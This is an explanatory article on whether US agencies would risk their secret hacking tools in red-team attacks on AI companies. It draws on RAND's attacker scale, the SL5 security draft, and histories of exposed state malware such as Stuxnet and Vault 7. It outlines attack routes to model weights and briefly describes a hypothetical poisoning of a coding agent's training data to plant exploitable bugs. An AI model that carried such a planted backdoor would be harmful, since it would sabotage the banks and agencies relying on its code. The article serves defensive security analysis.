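# Protecting sources and methods: would government testers use their best capabilities against a friendly AI company?

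## What are sources and methods, and what would a government attack test on an AI company involve?

Sources and methods are the people, tools, techniques and access that an intelligence agency uses to obtain information. An official who passes documents to a foreign service is a source. A way of entering a locked office without leaving a trace is a method, and so is a program that copies files from a minister's phone. Agencies keep all of these secret because most of them work only as long as the target does not know about them.

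In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed that American intelligence agencies and military cyber units carry out test attacks on American AI companies to learn whether an elite foreign state could steal or tamper with the companies' models. The units that can best imitate such a state have similar tools, and they could lose some of those tools by using them in a test. No public record establishes which tools they would use.

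### The legal duty

In the United States the protection of sources and methods is a statutory duty. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, "shall protect" them from unauthorised disclosure, in the words of the law as printed in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and may delegate the duty to one person only, the principal deputy. Congress tightened the text in 2022. According to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*, it added an obligation to set and enforce policies for protection, and it turned the Director's "guidelines" on classification and access into "requirements". (A further amendment in December 2025 moved the duty from subsection (i) to subsection (h), so older citations give the wrong letter.)

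The courts have read the duty broadly. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the government over an appeals court's narrower reading. The appeals court had ruled that a researcher who supplied information counted as an "intelligence source" only if the CIA could prove that it needed confidentiality to get that type of information, according to the syllabus in the official U.S. Reports. The U.S. Department of Justice called the Supreme Court's decision a major victory for the CIA in *Supreme Court Decides Sims* (1985).

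None of this forbids an attack test. On a plain reading, the statute concerns *unauthorised* disclosure, and an agency that approves a tool for a test has authorised its use. The same section requires the Director to establish procedures for conflicts between the need to share intelligence and the need to protect its sources. So the agencies have a choice, but there is a legal duty to protect sources and methods and no comparable duty to test AI companies.

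### Why states would attack an AI company

The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. A thief also needs the model's architecture, but the research institute RAND considered this harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to infer it from them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Those models are long out of date, but weights are worth stealing because making a model costs so much more than running one.

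The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend American networks, said in December 2026 that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Three months earlier, the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency had warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation by Chinese firms (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because it can work through ordinary customer access, the warning is better evidence that Chinese firms want the capabilities of US models than that they have broken into US AI companies.

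Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the motive to grow as AI automates AI research. A model's value would then lie increasingly in the research it does inside the company, and a rival state would have strong reasons to acquire it or stop others from having it. A state might also prefer to alter a model and leave it in place. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a hypothetical case in which Chinese operatives poison a coding agent's training data, and the agent then writes subtle, exploitable bugs into the software of American banks and government departments.

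### Testing the model and testing the company

Government contact with AI companies is already close, but much of it concerns what the models can do. The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, and a top official says it wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) likened the agency's recent dealings with the companies, which arose from worries about encryption, to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA later described its work with the companies against foreign spying, but did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

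A company gives access to an evaluator who is testing whether its model can break codes. An attack test checks whether someone without permission could get in and steal the model. A company might have a harmless model and weak security, or the reverse, and the two kinds of test require skills that barely overlap.

In an attack test, an authorised group called a red team attacks an organisation to test its defences. The team and its host first agree rules of engagement, which set what the team may attack, which methods it may use and when it must stop. The team then looks for a chain of steps that leads to the target. At an AI company, this chain might start with a zero-day in the browser on an engineer's laptop. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not know about and so has not fixed. The testers use an exploit, working code that takes advantage of the flaw, to gain control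 of the laptop. They leave an implant, hidden software or hardware that gives lasting access, and wait until the engineer logs in to a more valuable system. If the weights are on machines with no outside connection, the testers may need close access, an operation that requires being physically near the target, its equipment or its supply chain. Afterwards they explain to the company how they got in, so that it can block that route.

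Every step of the test leaves evidence that people outside the government can study. The company's monitoring may record the exploit as it runs, an engineer may recover the implant from a disk, and the final report may describe both. Practitioners call a capability "burned" when exposure has made it useless or much less useful.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Testers need to decide how strong an attacker to imitate. RAND interviewed 32 experts, six of them government national security personnel, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacities" (OC). It matched each with a security level (SL) for a system that could stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reprinted the definitions, which remain the field's common vocabulary.

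| Attacker | Rough scale of one operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with legitimate access | SL3 likely stops them |
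| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

The strongest states routinely carry out OC4 operations, and each can run more than a hundred a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that those states care about most. An OC5 operation has a thousand people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art in computing, human intelligence and physical operations, and they can use legal cover and intercepted communications.

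The billion dollars is the budget for the specific operation and doesn't include the infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. A private contractor with a billion dollars would therefore fall short of OC5, because much of what defines the category is secret and not for sale. RAND is also more cautious about the defence at this level. It says an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations, while systems at lower levels "likely" thwart most of the operations they are meant to stop.

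The other half of the framework is a list of attack vectors, the routes an attacker can take towards the weights. RAND counted 38 in nine categories. It included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known flaws in outdated software; zero-days, singly or in bulk |
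| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Backdoors planted in products; weak encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Misconfiguration; a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific | 5 | Sabotaged machine-learning software; distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching isolated networks; reading stray emissions; wiretaps |
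| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment; vendors who hold information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a candidate in a job |

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight vectors scored as likely infeasible for attackers below OC4 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Those scores deserve some caution, because the experts agreed much less about strong attackers than about weak ones. They disagreed most about two vectors, one of which was bulk access to zero-days. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so RAND thought its assessments might well be too low. Public knowledge of OC5 attackers is therefore weakest where a company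 would most like to know what it faces, which is the best argument for asking the agencies to do the testing, since they know what their own side can do.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the framework from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, listing 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Participants in their workshop treated human intelligence as the highest-priority threat because an insight can be passed on in conversation, while weights take up terabytes.

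### Where SL5 stands

SL5 is still a goal. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit effort that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and government security specialists. Its page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, acknowledges that current best practice at the leading AI companies falls short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts their security at roughly SL3, but this is an outside estimate and should carry only modest weight.

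The task force's draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 of March 2026, aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and is written as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Model development would move onto a network with no external connections. Machines that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, and would run only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave would also have a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth. Because the weights are so large, a thief who had beaten every other defence would still be unable to send them out in any useful time. The buildings would follow the rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against stray emissions.

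The authors doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Methods for testing at this level are also unfinished. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research training programme, lists red-teaming frameworks for SL5 among the things the team is still developing.

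The methods testers would need depend on whether a company's security is closer to SL3 or SL5. If the SL3 estimate is about right, a state team could probably get into a leading AI company today without using its most secret tools. As companies adopt measures like those in the draft, the easy routes over the network close, and more of the remaining routes involve unknown flaws, tampered equipment and people. The better a company's defences become, the more a realistic test would require the methods that agencies most want to keep hidden.

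### Two proposals for government attacks

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, made the more ambitious proposal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). The paper calls for quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The NSA, US Cyber Command (the military's cyber force) and the CIA would lead them, using zero-day exploits, physical intrusion, social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) and other techniques of a highly capable adversary. Some tests would start with an insider's credentials. The exercises would include state techniques that commercial testers cannot reproduce, and companies would have to fix critical findings quickly.

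Repairing flaws quickly conflicts with keeping tools secret, because a company cannot fix a flaw without learning what it is. If the flaw is in a widely used product, the vendor has to supply the fix and will send it to every customer, including foreign intelligence targets. Quarterly tests at several companies would raise this problem many times a year. Nevo gives no rule for handling it. The closest the essay comes is acknowledging, in a remark about hardware, that "sensitivities" have kept the government from sharing some of its anti-tamper technology.

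Banerjee and Aarne, whose main worry is tampering, propose starting with a smaller programme. Intelligence community teams would try to break into training-data stores, computing clusters and development pipelines. Private firms that specialise in machine-learning security would assume an attacker already had such access and try to corrupt a model, using replica systems to avoid ruining a real training run. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, two or three more would join in the second year, and by the third year the programme could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts or critical-infrastructure status. As a precedent they cite Eligible Receiver 97, a Defense Department exercise in which the NSA's red team used only publicly available tools. They do not specify which tools the new teams should use.

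The paper proposes classifying the results so that adversaries don't learn the companies' weaknesses, and sharing anonymised lessons among the participants. Classification might also protect the testers' tools, since fewer people would read the report, but it would not erase what the company's own monitoring recorded during the attack. The paper also proposes that agencies share intelligence with developers on zero-days that affect AI infrastructure, but it doesn't say whether this includes flaws that the agencies keep for their own use.

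Neither proposal explains how the secret tools would stay secret. Both are policy papers, and their authors may have assumed that the agencies would settle this among themselves. An agency could keep its tools secret simply by not using them in the test.

### What the agencies would be risking

Nevo explicitly names zero-days and physical intrusion. The phrase "other techniques" covers implants and the recruitment of insiders, and any serious attempt to imitate OC5 would include them. These four capabilities lose their value in different ways, but an observation RAND made about state attackers applies to all of them. A state builds such a capability once and uses it repeatedly, so each further attack costs it little. Outsiders often price an attack instead by what it costs to build, for example $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. By the same reasoning,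 an agency whose tool is exposed loses all the later operations that the tool would have served, which may be worth far more than the $500,000.

An agency can quickly lose all use of a zero-day exploit. Once the vendor learns of the flaw and repairs it, the exploit fails against every target that installs the update. The agency can look for another flaw, but it cannot control when it will find one or whether the new one will give access to the same targets.

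An implant reveals more about past operations. A defender who has a sample can search other networks and old backups for the same code or hiding place, and may uncover operations that ended years ago. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011 and had plans to place millions of implants, physical and digital. If implants share parts, the capture of one could expose many others.

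Some close-access methods are already public. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and nobody needs to keep that secret. Agencies have more reason to guard a way of opening tamper-proof hardware unnoticed, a disguise for a listening device, or a supplier's quiet cooperation. A target that learns of these can change its locks, inspections or suppliers, even though no vendor can patch them. Cameras at the company's door may also record the faces of undercover officers.

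Recruitment depends on people whom an agency cannot replace by buying or writing something new. A test in California would put at risk the officers who make the approach, their cover identities, and the agency's methods of finding and working on potential recruits. No agency would use a real foreign source for such a test. An employee who was approached would remember it and could describe it to their next employer.

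## How have secret state hacking tools been exposed?

The public knows more about how agencies lose software than about how they lose other capabilities, because security companies analyze captured code and publish what they find, whereas a failed attempt to recruit a source usually stays classified. Five cases that became public between 2010 and 2017 are documented well enough for outsiders to follow. They cover four routes of exposure: uncontrolled spread, forensic work by a victim, the data that security companies collect from their customers, and theft or leaks from an agency's own stores.

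| Case | Main route of exposure | Known use before exposure | State behind the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (2010) | Uncontrolled spread | More than two years | United States, according to journalists; no official confirmation |
| Regin (2014) | Forensic work by a victim | About six years | Britain, in the best-known attack, according to leaked documents and Belgian prosecutors; Britain has not acknowledged it |
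| Equation Group (2015) | Data from security software | About 14 years | United States, according to former NSA employees |
| Shadow Brokers (2016–17) | Theft or leak | More than five years for the best-known exploit | United States, according to journalists and former officials |
| Vault 7 (2017) | Theft by an employee | Not public | United States; the CIA's own review treats the tools as its own |

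The periods of use are minimums, because they run from the earliest trace anyone has found. They also come only from tools that somebody caught. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many tools were retired undetected, so although the cases are good evidence of how exposure happens, they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Stuxnet: a worm that travelled too far

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it tampered with the small industrial computers that control the equipment and fed them false readings to hide the damage. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that an early version tried to close valves on the centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Later versions changed how fast the centrifuges spun.

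The control computers probably had no internet connection, so the attackers designed the worm to spread through USB sticks and local networks. It spread far beyond Natanz, and the antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how the American security company Symantec then monitored traffic to the worm's control servers. By the end of September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines. Roughly 60% were in Iran, but the machines' addresses came from more than 155 countries.

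Each copy of the worm also carried a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's researchers used those records to trace 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. They could date the attacks on each organisation.

Vendors reacted quickly to Stuxnet, which relied on four flaws that Microsoft had not repaired. Within three months of the first report, Microsoft had fixed two of them and acknowledged the others. VeriSign, which issues digital certificates, had cancelled two stolen certificates that made parts of the worm look like genuine commercial software. Two of the four flaws had already been partly public. A criminal program had used one in 2008, and a security magazine had described another in April 2009. A flaw can apparently stay useful for a year or more after it becomes partly public, until someone connects it with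 an important attack.

Stuxnet was in use well before 2010. Somebody submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and its control servers dated from 2005. That version spread only through project files for Siemens engineering software and exploited no Microsoft flaws. Nobody recognised it until Symantec had studied later versions, which were easier to notice. McDonald and colleagues suspect that the developers made the worm more aggressive because the early version had not fully achieved its goal, though they could not tell whether that version had worked.

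Symantec's researchers did not attribute Stuxnet to any state. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) describes it as created by the US. Journalists usually take the same view, often naming Israel as a partner. Neither government has formally confirmed this.

Uncontrolled spread is the easiest of the four routes to rule out in a test, because the rules of engagement can forbid code that copies itself, but isolated networks make this harder. Stuxnet's makers could not count on sending it orders once it was inside, so they built everything it needed for the sabotage into the program. Anyone who captured a complete copy could therefore study the whole weapon. A tool meant to enter the isolated networks of the draft SL5 standard would face the same constraint.

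### Regin: what a victim's investigators can find

Regin's makers designed it for long-term spying. According to Symantec's *Regin* (2015), it could steal passwords, take screenshots, watch network traffic and recover deleted files, and its operators could add modules for a particular target. One module collected the commands that engineers send to mobile-phone base stations. *The Regin Platform* (2014), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, includes part of a log of commands sent to 136 of one phone operator's cells over about a month in 2008.

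The best-documented victim is Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company. Its staff noticed a faulty mail server in the summer of 2012 and took it for a routine problem. When the trouble returned in June 2013, they found malware, and the company called in the authorities and Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had broken into the most sensitive parts of the network in 2011, as The Intercept later reconstructed from leaked documents. The Intercept (2015) identified the malware as Regin.

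In late August 2013 the malware deleted itself from the infected machines within minutes, but the investigators had already made copies. They traced the stolen data to rented servers in several countries and asked the hosting companies who had paid. The customer names were fake, and one German address was that of a theatre. Some payments came from prepaid cards bought anonymously in Britain. The code also contained the names "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride", which appear in documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden as names for a tool used by GCHQ and the NSA.

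The Belgians still thought this evidence too circumstantial for a court. The leaked documents themselves, which described the hacking of three Belgacom engineers, convinced them that Britain was responsible. A report by the Belgian federal prosecutor blamed GCHQ, according to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation*. The British Home Office reportedly refused to help the inquiry, saying that doing so could jeopardise British sovereignty and security (South China Morning Post). Belgacom replaced thousands of computers and committed more than $55 million to security, some of which it spent on "ethical hackers" who routinely try to break into its networks.

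Other pieces of Regin reached the security industry separately. A customer sent Symantec a file in December 2013 (SecurityWeek), and the company published its findings in November 2014. Kaspersky, which had been tracking Regin for years, identified 27 victim organisations in 14 countries. Its report included detection rules, file fingerprints and server addresses so that any network administrator could look for the same code. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, described the threat in a public alert, *Regin Malware*, and said that nobody had identified American targets.

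Symantec dates the first known version of Regin to between 2008 and 2011, when its operators abruptly withdrew it. Kaspersky noted that antivirus products began detecting Regin around March 2011, but neither company established that the detections caused the withdrawal. The operators kept using the platform. Kaspersky knew of an infection by a newer version that was still active in the spring of 2014, months after the Belgacom affair became public.

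Three technical findings bear directly on a test:

- Removing Regin did not remove all the evidence. The clean-up often left encrypted files behind, and sometimes a small marker file that let Kaspersky recognise machines that no longer had the malware.
- Kaspersky recovered 24 encrypted stores of Regin's modules and data from several victims. The operators had used about a dozen keys, but most files opened with the same one. A key found on one victim's machine could therefore help to read files from another's.
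- Neither company learned for certain how Regin got in. Symantec never obtained the program that installed it, and Kaspersky found no exploits.

An implant can therefore be exposed while the exploit that delivered it stays secret. In the Belgacom case, however, leaked documents revealed that GCHQ had got in by luring engineers to a fake version of LinkedIn and putting malware on their computers. In a consensual test, the company would learn the method without a leak, because the testers are supposed to tell it afterwards how they got in.

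### The Equation Group: one module leads to a whole arsenal

Kaspersky found the Equation Group, its name for the makers of a large set of spying tools, while it was investigating something else. A computer in the Middle East was infected with so many spying programs that the company's researchers nicknamed it the "Magnet of Threats". It carried Regin and tools from at least four other groups, but one module matched none of them. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes how the researchers statistically compared the module's code with other samples and checked what else had used its control servers. This led them to three more families of malware, and further work uncovered two others. A rival intelligence service watching an infected machine can also capture the tools on it.

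The group's operators first used a small program to check whether a victim was interesting. If so, they installed a full spying platform, and if not, they removed the malware. One module could rewrite the firmware, the built-in software that runs a hard drive, on drives from about a dozen brands. An implant there survives even when the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system. Kaspersky found only a few victims of this module and inferred that the group kept it for the most valuable targets or for very unusual circumstances.

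This is useful evidence of how agencies treat their best tools, since the group appears to have used the module sparingly even against real intelligence targets. It would be surprising if such an organisation used it freely on a friendly company. The evidence is limited, though, because Kaspersky saw only the infections that its own products and servers could detect, and a module this well hidden may have been more common than it looked.

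The group had been active since 2001, and perhaps since 1996. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, but the malware could delete itself, so Kaspersky thought the true total was probably in the tens of thousands. It also found more than 300 internet domains and 100 servers that the group used. Kaspersky had taken over about two dozen of the domains, so that infected machines reported to it instead of the attackers.

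Shared exploits also linked the group to Stuxnet. The group's 2008 worm, Fanny, used two zero-days that later appeared in Stuxnet, and Kaspersky concluded that the two teams were either the same or working closely together. Kaspersky says its software blocked Fanny in December 2008, but the company did not understand what it had caught until years later. If an analyst had looked closely at the time, Microsoft might have fixed both flaws before Stuxnet's makers could use them.

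The data that security products send back to their makers, known as telemetry, can be very intrusive. Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* describes a case involving a home computer in or near Baltimore. While studying the Equation Group, the company had sent its customers' machines "silent" signatures, trial detection rules that report a match without alerting the user. The rules were crude, and one produced almost 1.5 million hits in September 2014, most of them presumably false. The real matches included this computer, which had 37 different suspicious files. Its owner had left automatic submission of unknown malware switched on (Kaspersky), so the antivirus program sent the company a copy of an archive that contained what looked like source code for the group's tools and four documents with classification markings.

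Kaspersky said that the analyst told the chief executive, who ordered the archive deleted, and that nothing left the company's network. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Russian hackers obtained the material after Kaspersky's software detected it. Kaspersky was defending its reputation, so its account deserves some caution. It also said the material could have leaked another way, because the owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a backdoor. Kaspersky did not name a state behind the Equation Group. Former NSA employees told Reuters that the group was an NSA project, and the agency declined to comment on Kaspersky's later review (Fortune (2017)).

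An AI company's laptops may well run similar products. If so, a security vendor could automatically receive a copy of the agency's implant before the testers or the company knew anything had gone wrong. The vendor would not be bound by the rules of engagement or any promise of secrecy unless someone had thought to include it.

### Shadow Brokers and Vault 7: losses from the agencies' own stores

According to Kaspersky, the Shadow Brokers first appeared on 13 August 2016, when they claimed to have files belonging to the Equation Group. It has never become public who they were or how they got the files. They demanded money, complained that nobody was paying, and in April 2017 published a batch that included EternalBlue, an exploit for breaking into Windows computers. The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and one former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal",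 according to *Washington Post* reporting discussed in emptywheel's *The EternalBlue Source Might Have Been Able to “Fish DOD with Dynamite”*.

The same release exposed operations as well as tools. Its documents indicated that the NSA had penetrated part of the SWIFT banking network in the Middle East, which reportedly let it see the finances of Palestinian banks, among others (Fortune (2017)). Files stolen from an agency may explain what an implant was for, which a victim who recovers the implant would otherwise have to work out.

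The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, a month before the exploit appeared (International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*). Many owners had not installed the fix by 12 May, when WannaCry began to spread. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue. It reached at least 150 countries within days, according to Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). NotPetya, a destructive program that also used EternalBlue, followed on 27 June and struck Ukraine first. A White House assessment put its worldwide damage at about $10 billion, a rough figure. EternalBlue accounts for only part of that damage, because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords. The US government has blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya,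 which would mean that two of America's adversaries used what was reportedly an American exploit.

Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking tools, is the case with the best official record. WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the collection, which showed how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones abroad and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices (Fortune (2024)). The agency investigated itself, and part of its review later became evidence in a court case. Senator Ron Wyden obtained the redacted excerpt from the Justice Department (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*).

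The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The range is so wide because the CIA did not monitor what users did on the network where it developed its hacking tools. Staff shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. Most of the sensitive tools were not held in compartments, which restrict access to a named list of people. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, from WikiLeaks. The report said that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss".

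They also faulted the unit for not preparing "mitigation packages", plans for limiting the damage if a tool became public. But the reviewers had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks lacked the folder containing the finished versions of the tools, partly because the agency had protected it better and partly because several terabytes were hard to carry away. The SL5 draft also makes large amounts of data hard to remove, by limiting the bandwidth out of a weight enclave.

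The Vault Seven leak alerted adversaries to the CIA's techniques and led the agency to shut down some operations, according to a *Washington Post* report that Schneier quotes in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, in July 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in February 2024 (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former CIA agent accused of sending classified information to WikiLeaks*). The judge said, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage." The sentence also covered child sexual abuse images.

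Tools have also leaked without being published. Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit, took classified material to his home in Maryland over almost five years and received a 66-month sentence in 2018. A senior Justice Department official said that Pho had made some of the intelligence community's capabilities "unusable" (UPI (2018)). Pho's location and job match those of the home computer's user in Kaspersky's report, but Kaspersky did not identify that user. More recently, a manager at an American defence contractor sold exploit components to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

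### How much of this risk would a test add?

Schulte and Pho could have taken the same files if the agencies had never used the tools against anyone. An agency that refuses to test AI companies therefore avoids only the exposure that comes from use. The tool it held back may still leak the following year, and the agency will then have given up the information from the test without protecting the tool. This possibility somewhat weakens the case against testing, because a tool that may soon leak is less valuable to protect. Testing still adds to the risk from storage, and nobody can work out the size of either risk from the public record.

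A test could also make the storage problem worse, because the testers would produce plans, logs and a report, and some people at the company would have to know about them. The CIA's reviewers, by contrast, recommended strict need-to-know access to zero-days and offensive tools, with tools, people and knowledge kept apart.

An agency could write separate software for tests and run it from separate servers, so that a captured test implant would not lead investigators to its foreign operations. It would have to be thorough, because shared coding habits can link programs. Kaspersky found an oddity in how the group's programmers had written a standard encryption routine that recurred in 20 compiled versions. But such resemblances can also mislead investigators. Regin's encryption code used the same unusual constants, yet Kaspersky judged from other differences that a separate group had written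 it.

A test that ended quietly could still expose the agency's tools years later. The early version of Stuxnet went unrecognised for years after someone uploaded it, and so did Fanny after Kaspersky's software blocked it. A file that the company's security staff don't recognise could stay in a backup or a vendor's archive until someone finds a similar one elsewhere.

GCHQ's false names and prepaid cards held up against a Belgian police inquiry, and it took leaked documents to identify the agency with confidence. In a consensual test, the company knows from the start whose code is on its machines. If a copy of the code got out along with that knowledge, a foreign government that found matching code in its own ministries would know whom to blame.

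## What does an agency risk by using a secret exploit on a friendly company?

An agency that breaks into a company with a secret exploit risks more than the flaw the exploit relies on. Suppose the testers get in through an engineer's browser, install an implant and control it from a rented server. If the company's staff reconstruct the intrusion, the agency could lose all of the following.

| What the agency may lose | How the loss happens | How hard it is to replace |
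|---|---|---|
| The flaw | The vendor repairs it | The agency needs another flaw in the same product |
| The technique | Vendors add a defence against the whole method | Every exploit that relies on the method needs rework |
| The implant | Security companies add its code to their detection rules | The agency must rewrite it and replace the copies already in use abroad |
| The infrastructure | Defenders block the servers and domains | Cheap, if the agency kept its test servers separate |
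| The secrecy of past operations | Investigators find the same traces in old records | Impossible |

An agency often risks losing more than one flaw. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), written for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, studied the trade in exploits and drew on interviews with about thirty people in or close to it. Modern phones and computers have several layers of defence, so attackers usually need an exploit chain, in which each exploit gets past one layer. If the company records the whole chain, the agency could lose the use of several flaws at once.

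A vendor that studies a captured exploit may be able to block the technique behind it as well as repair the flaw. A technique is a way of turning a certain kind of programming mistake into control of a machine, and it can outlive any single flaw. New defences can make a technique less valuable. Ablon reports in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, for example, that exploit developers shifted from one type of memory error to another after vendors introduced new defences in about 2007.

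Implants may cost more to replace than exploits. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues assumed that an implant takes at least four times the resources of an exploit. Using a broker's public price list, they estimated about $0.6 million to $1.9 million for an exploit and $2.5 million to $7.5 million for an implant, figures they call rough.

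An agency that loses an exploit also loses more than the price of a replacement. Peter Williams, the manager who sold exploit components to a Russian broker, stole at least eight that his employer was supposed to sell only to the US government and select allies, according to the Department of Justice. His resale contracts were worth up to $4 million. Williams admitted that the thefts had cost his employer an estimated $35 million, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). His employer therefore lost nearly nine times what the buyer had agreed to pay, not counting any intelligence that government customers lost.

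Replacing an exploit also takes time. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that developing one for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months, compared with days or weeks in the early 2000s. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated about a decade ago that the NSA held only "dozens" of zero-days and added a single-digit number each year (International Business Times). If that is still roughly right, losing one exploit could cancel out a good part of a year's additions.

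### Who finds out

The damage depends heavily on who learns of the exploit. The company poses the least danger because it has agreed to the test and has no foreign operations to protect against the agency. If no one else found out, the exploit would keep nearly all its value.

A vendor that learns of the flaw will repair it, and the agency can't count on the vendor to leave it open for a good cause. In 2020 and 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, shut down several Western-led counter-terrorism operations after finding that they used flaws in Android and Chrome (DeSombre Bernsen). The team normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details.

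A foreign state that found the exploit could do more harm by staying quiet. It could protect its own ministries, search old records for earlier intrusions, and plant false documents where it knows the Americans are looking. It could also use the exploit against American targets, because the vendor would not know to fix the flaw. An agency can see when a vendor releases a fix, but it may never learn that a foreign service has found the exploit.

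The foreign state may already have the same exploit. A few large companies make most of the world's software, so researchers increasingly find the same flaws independently. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments "can almost never be sure" that a capability is theirs alone. Middlemen may also sell one exploit to several buyers. Exposing a flaw that an adversary also holds deprives both sides of the exploit, and the United States may gain more than it loses. Ablon identifies how much rival stockpiles overlap as a big unknown.

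### Why an AI company is a risky place to use one

A leaked NSA manual for FOXACID, a system for delivering exploits to targets, offers some evidence of how the agency weighs the risk of discovery. According to Schneier on Security's *How the NSA Thinks About Secrecy and Risk*, operators might use a rare zero-day on a high-value target, but hold it back from a technically sophisticated one because the chance of discovery is too great. The manual is more than ten years old and concerns foreign targets. Still, a leading AI company is about as technically sophisticated as targets get, and testing its defences brings in no foreign intelligence to offset the risk.

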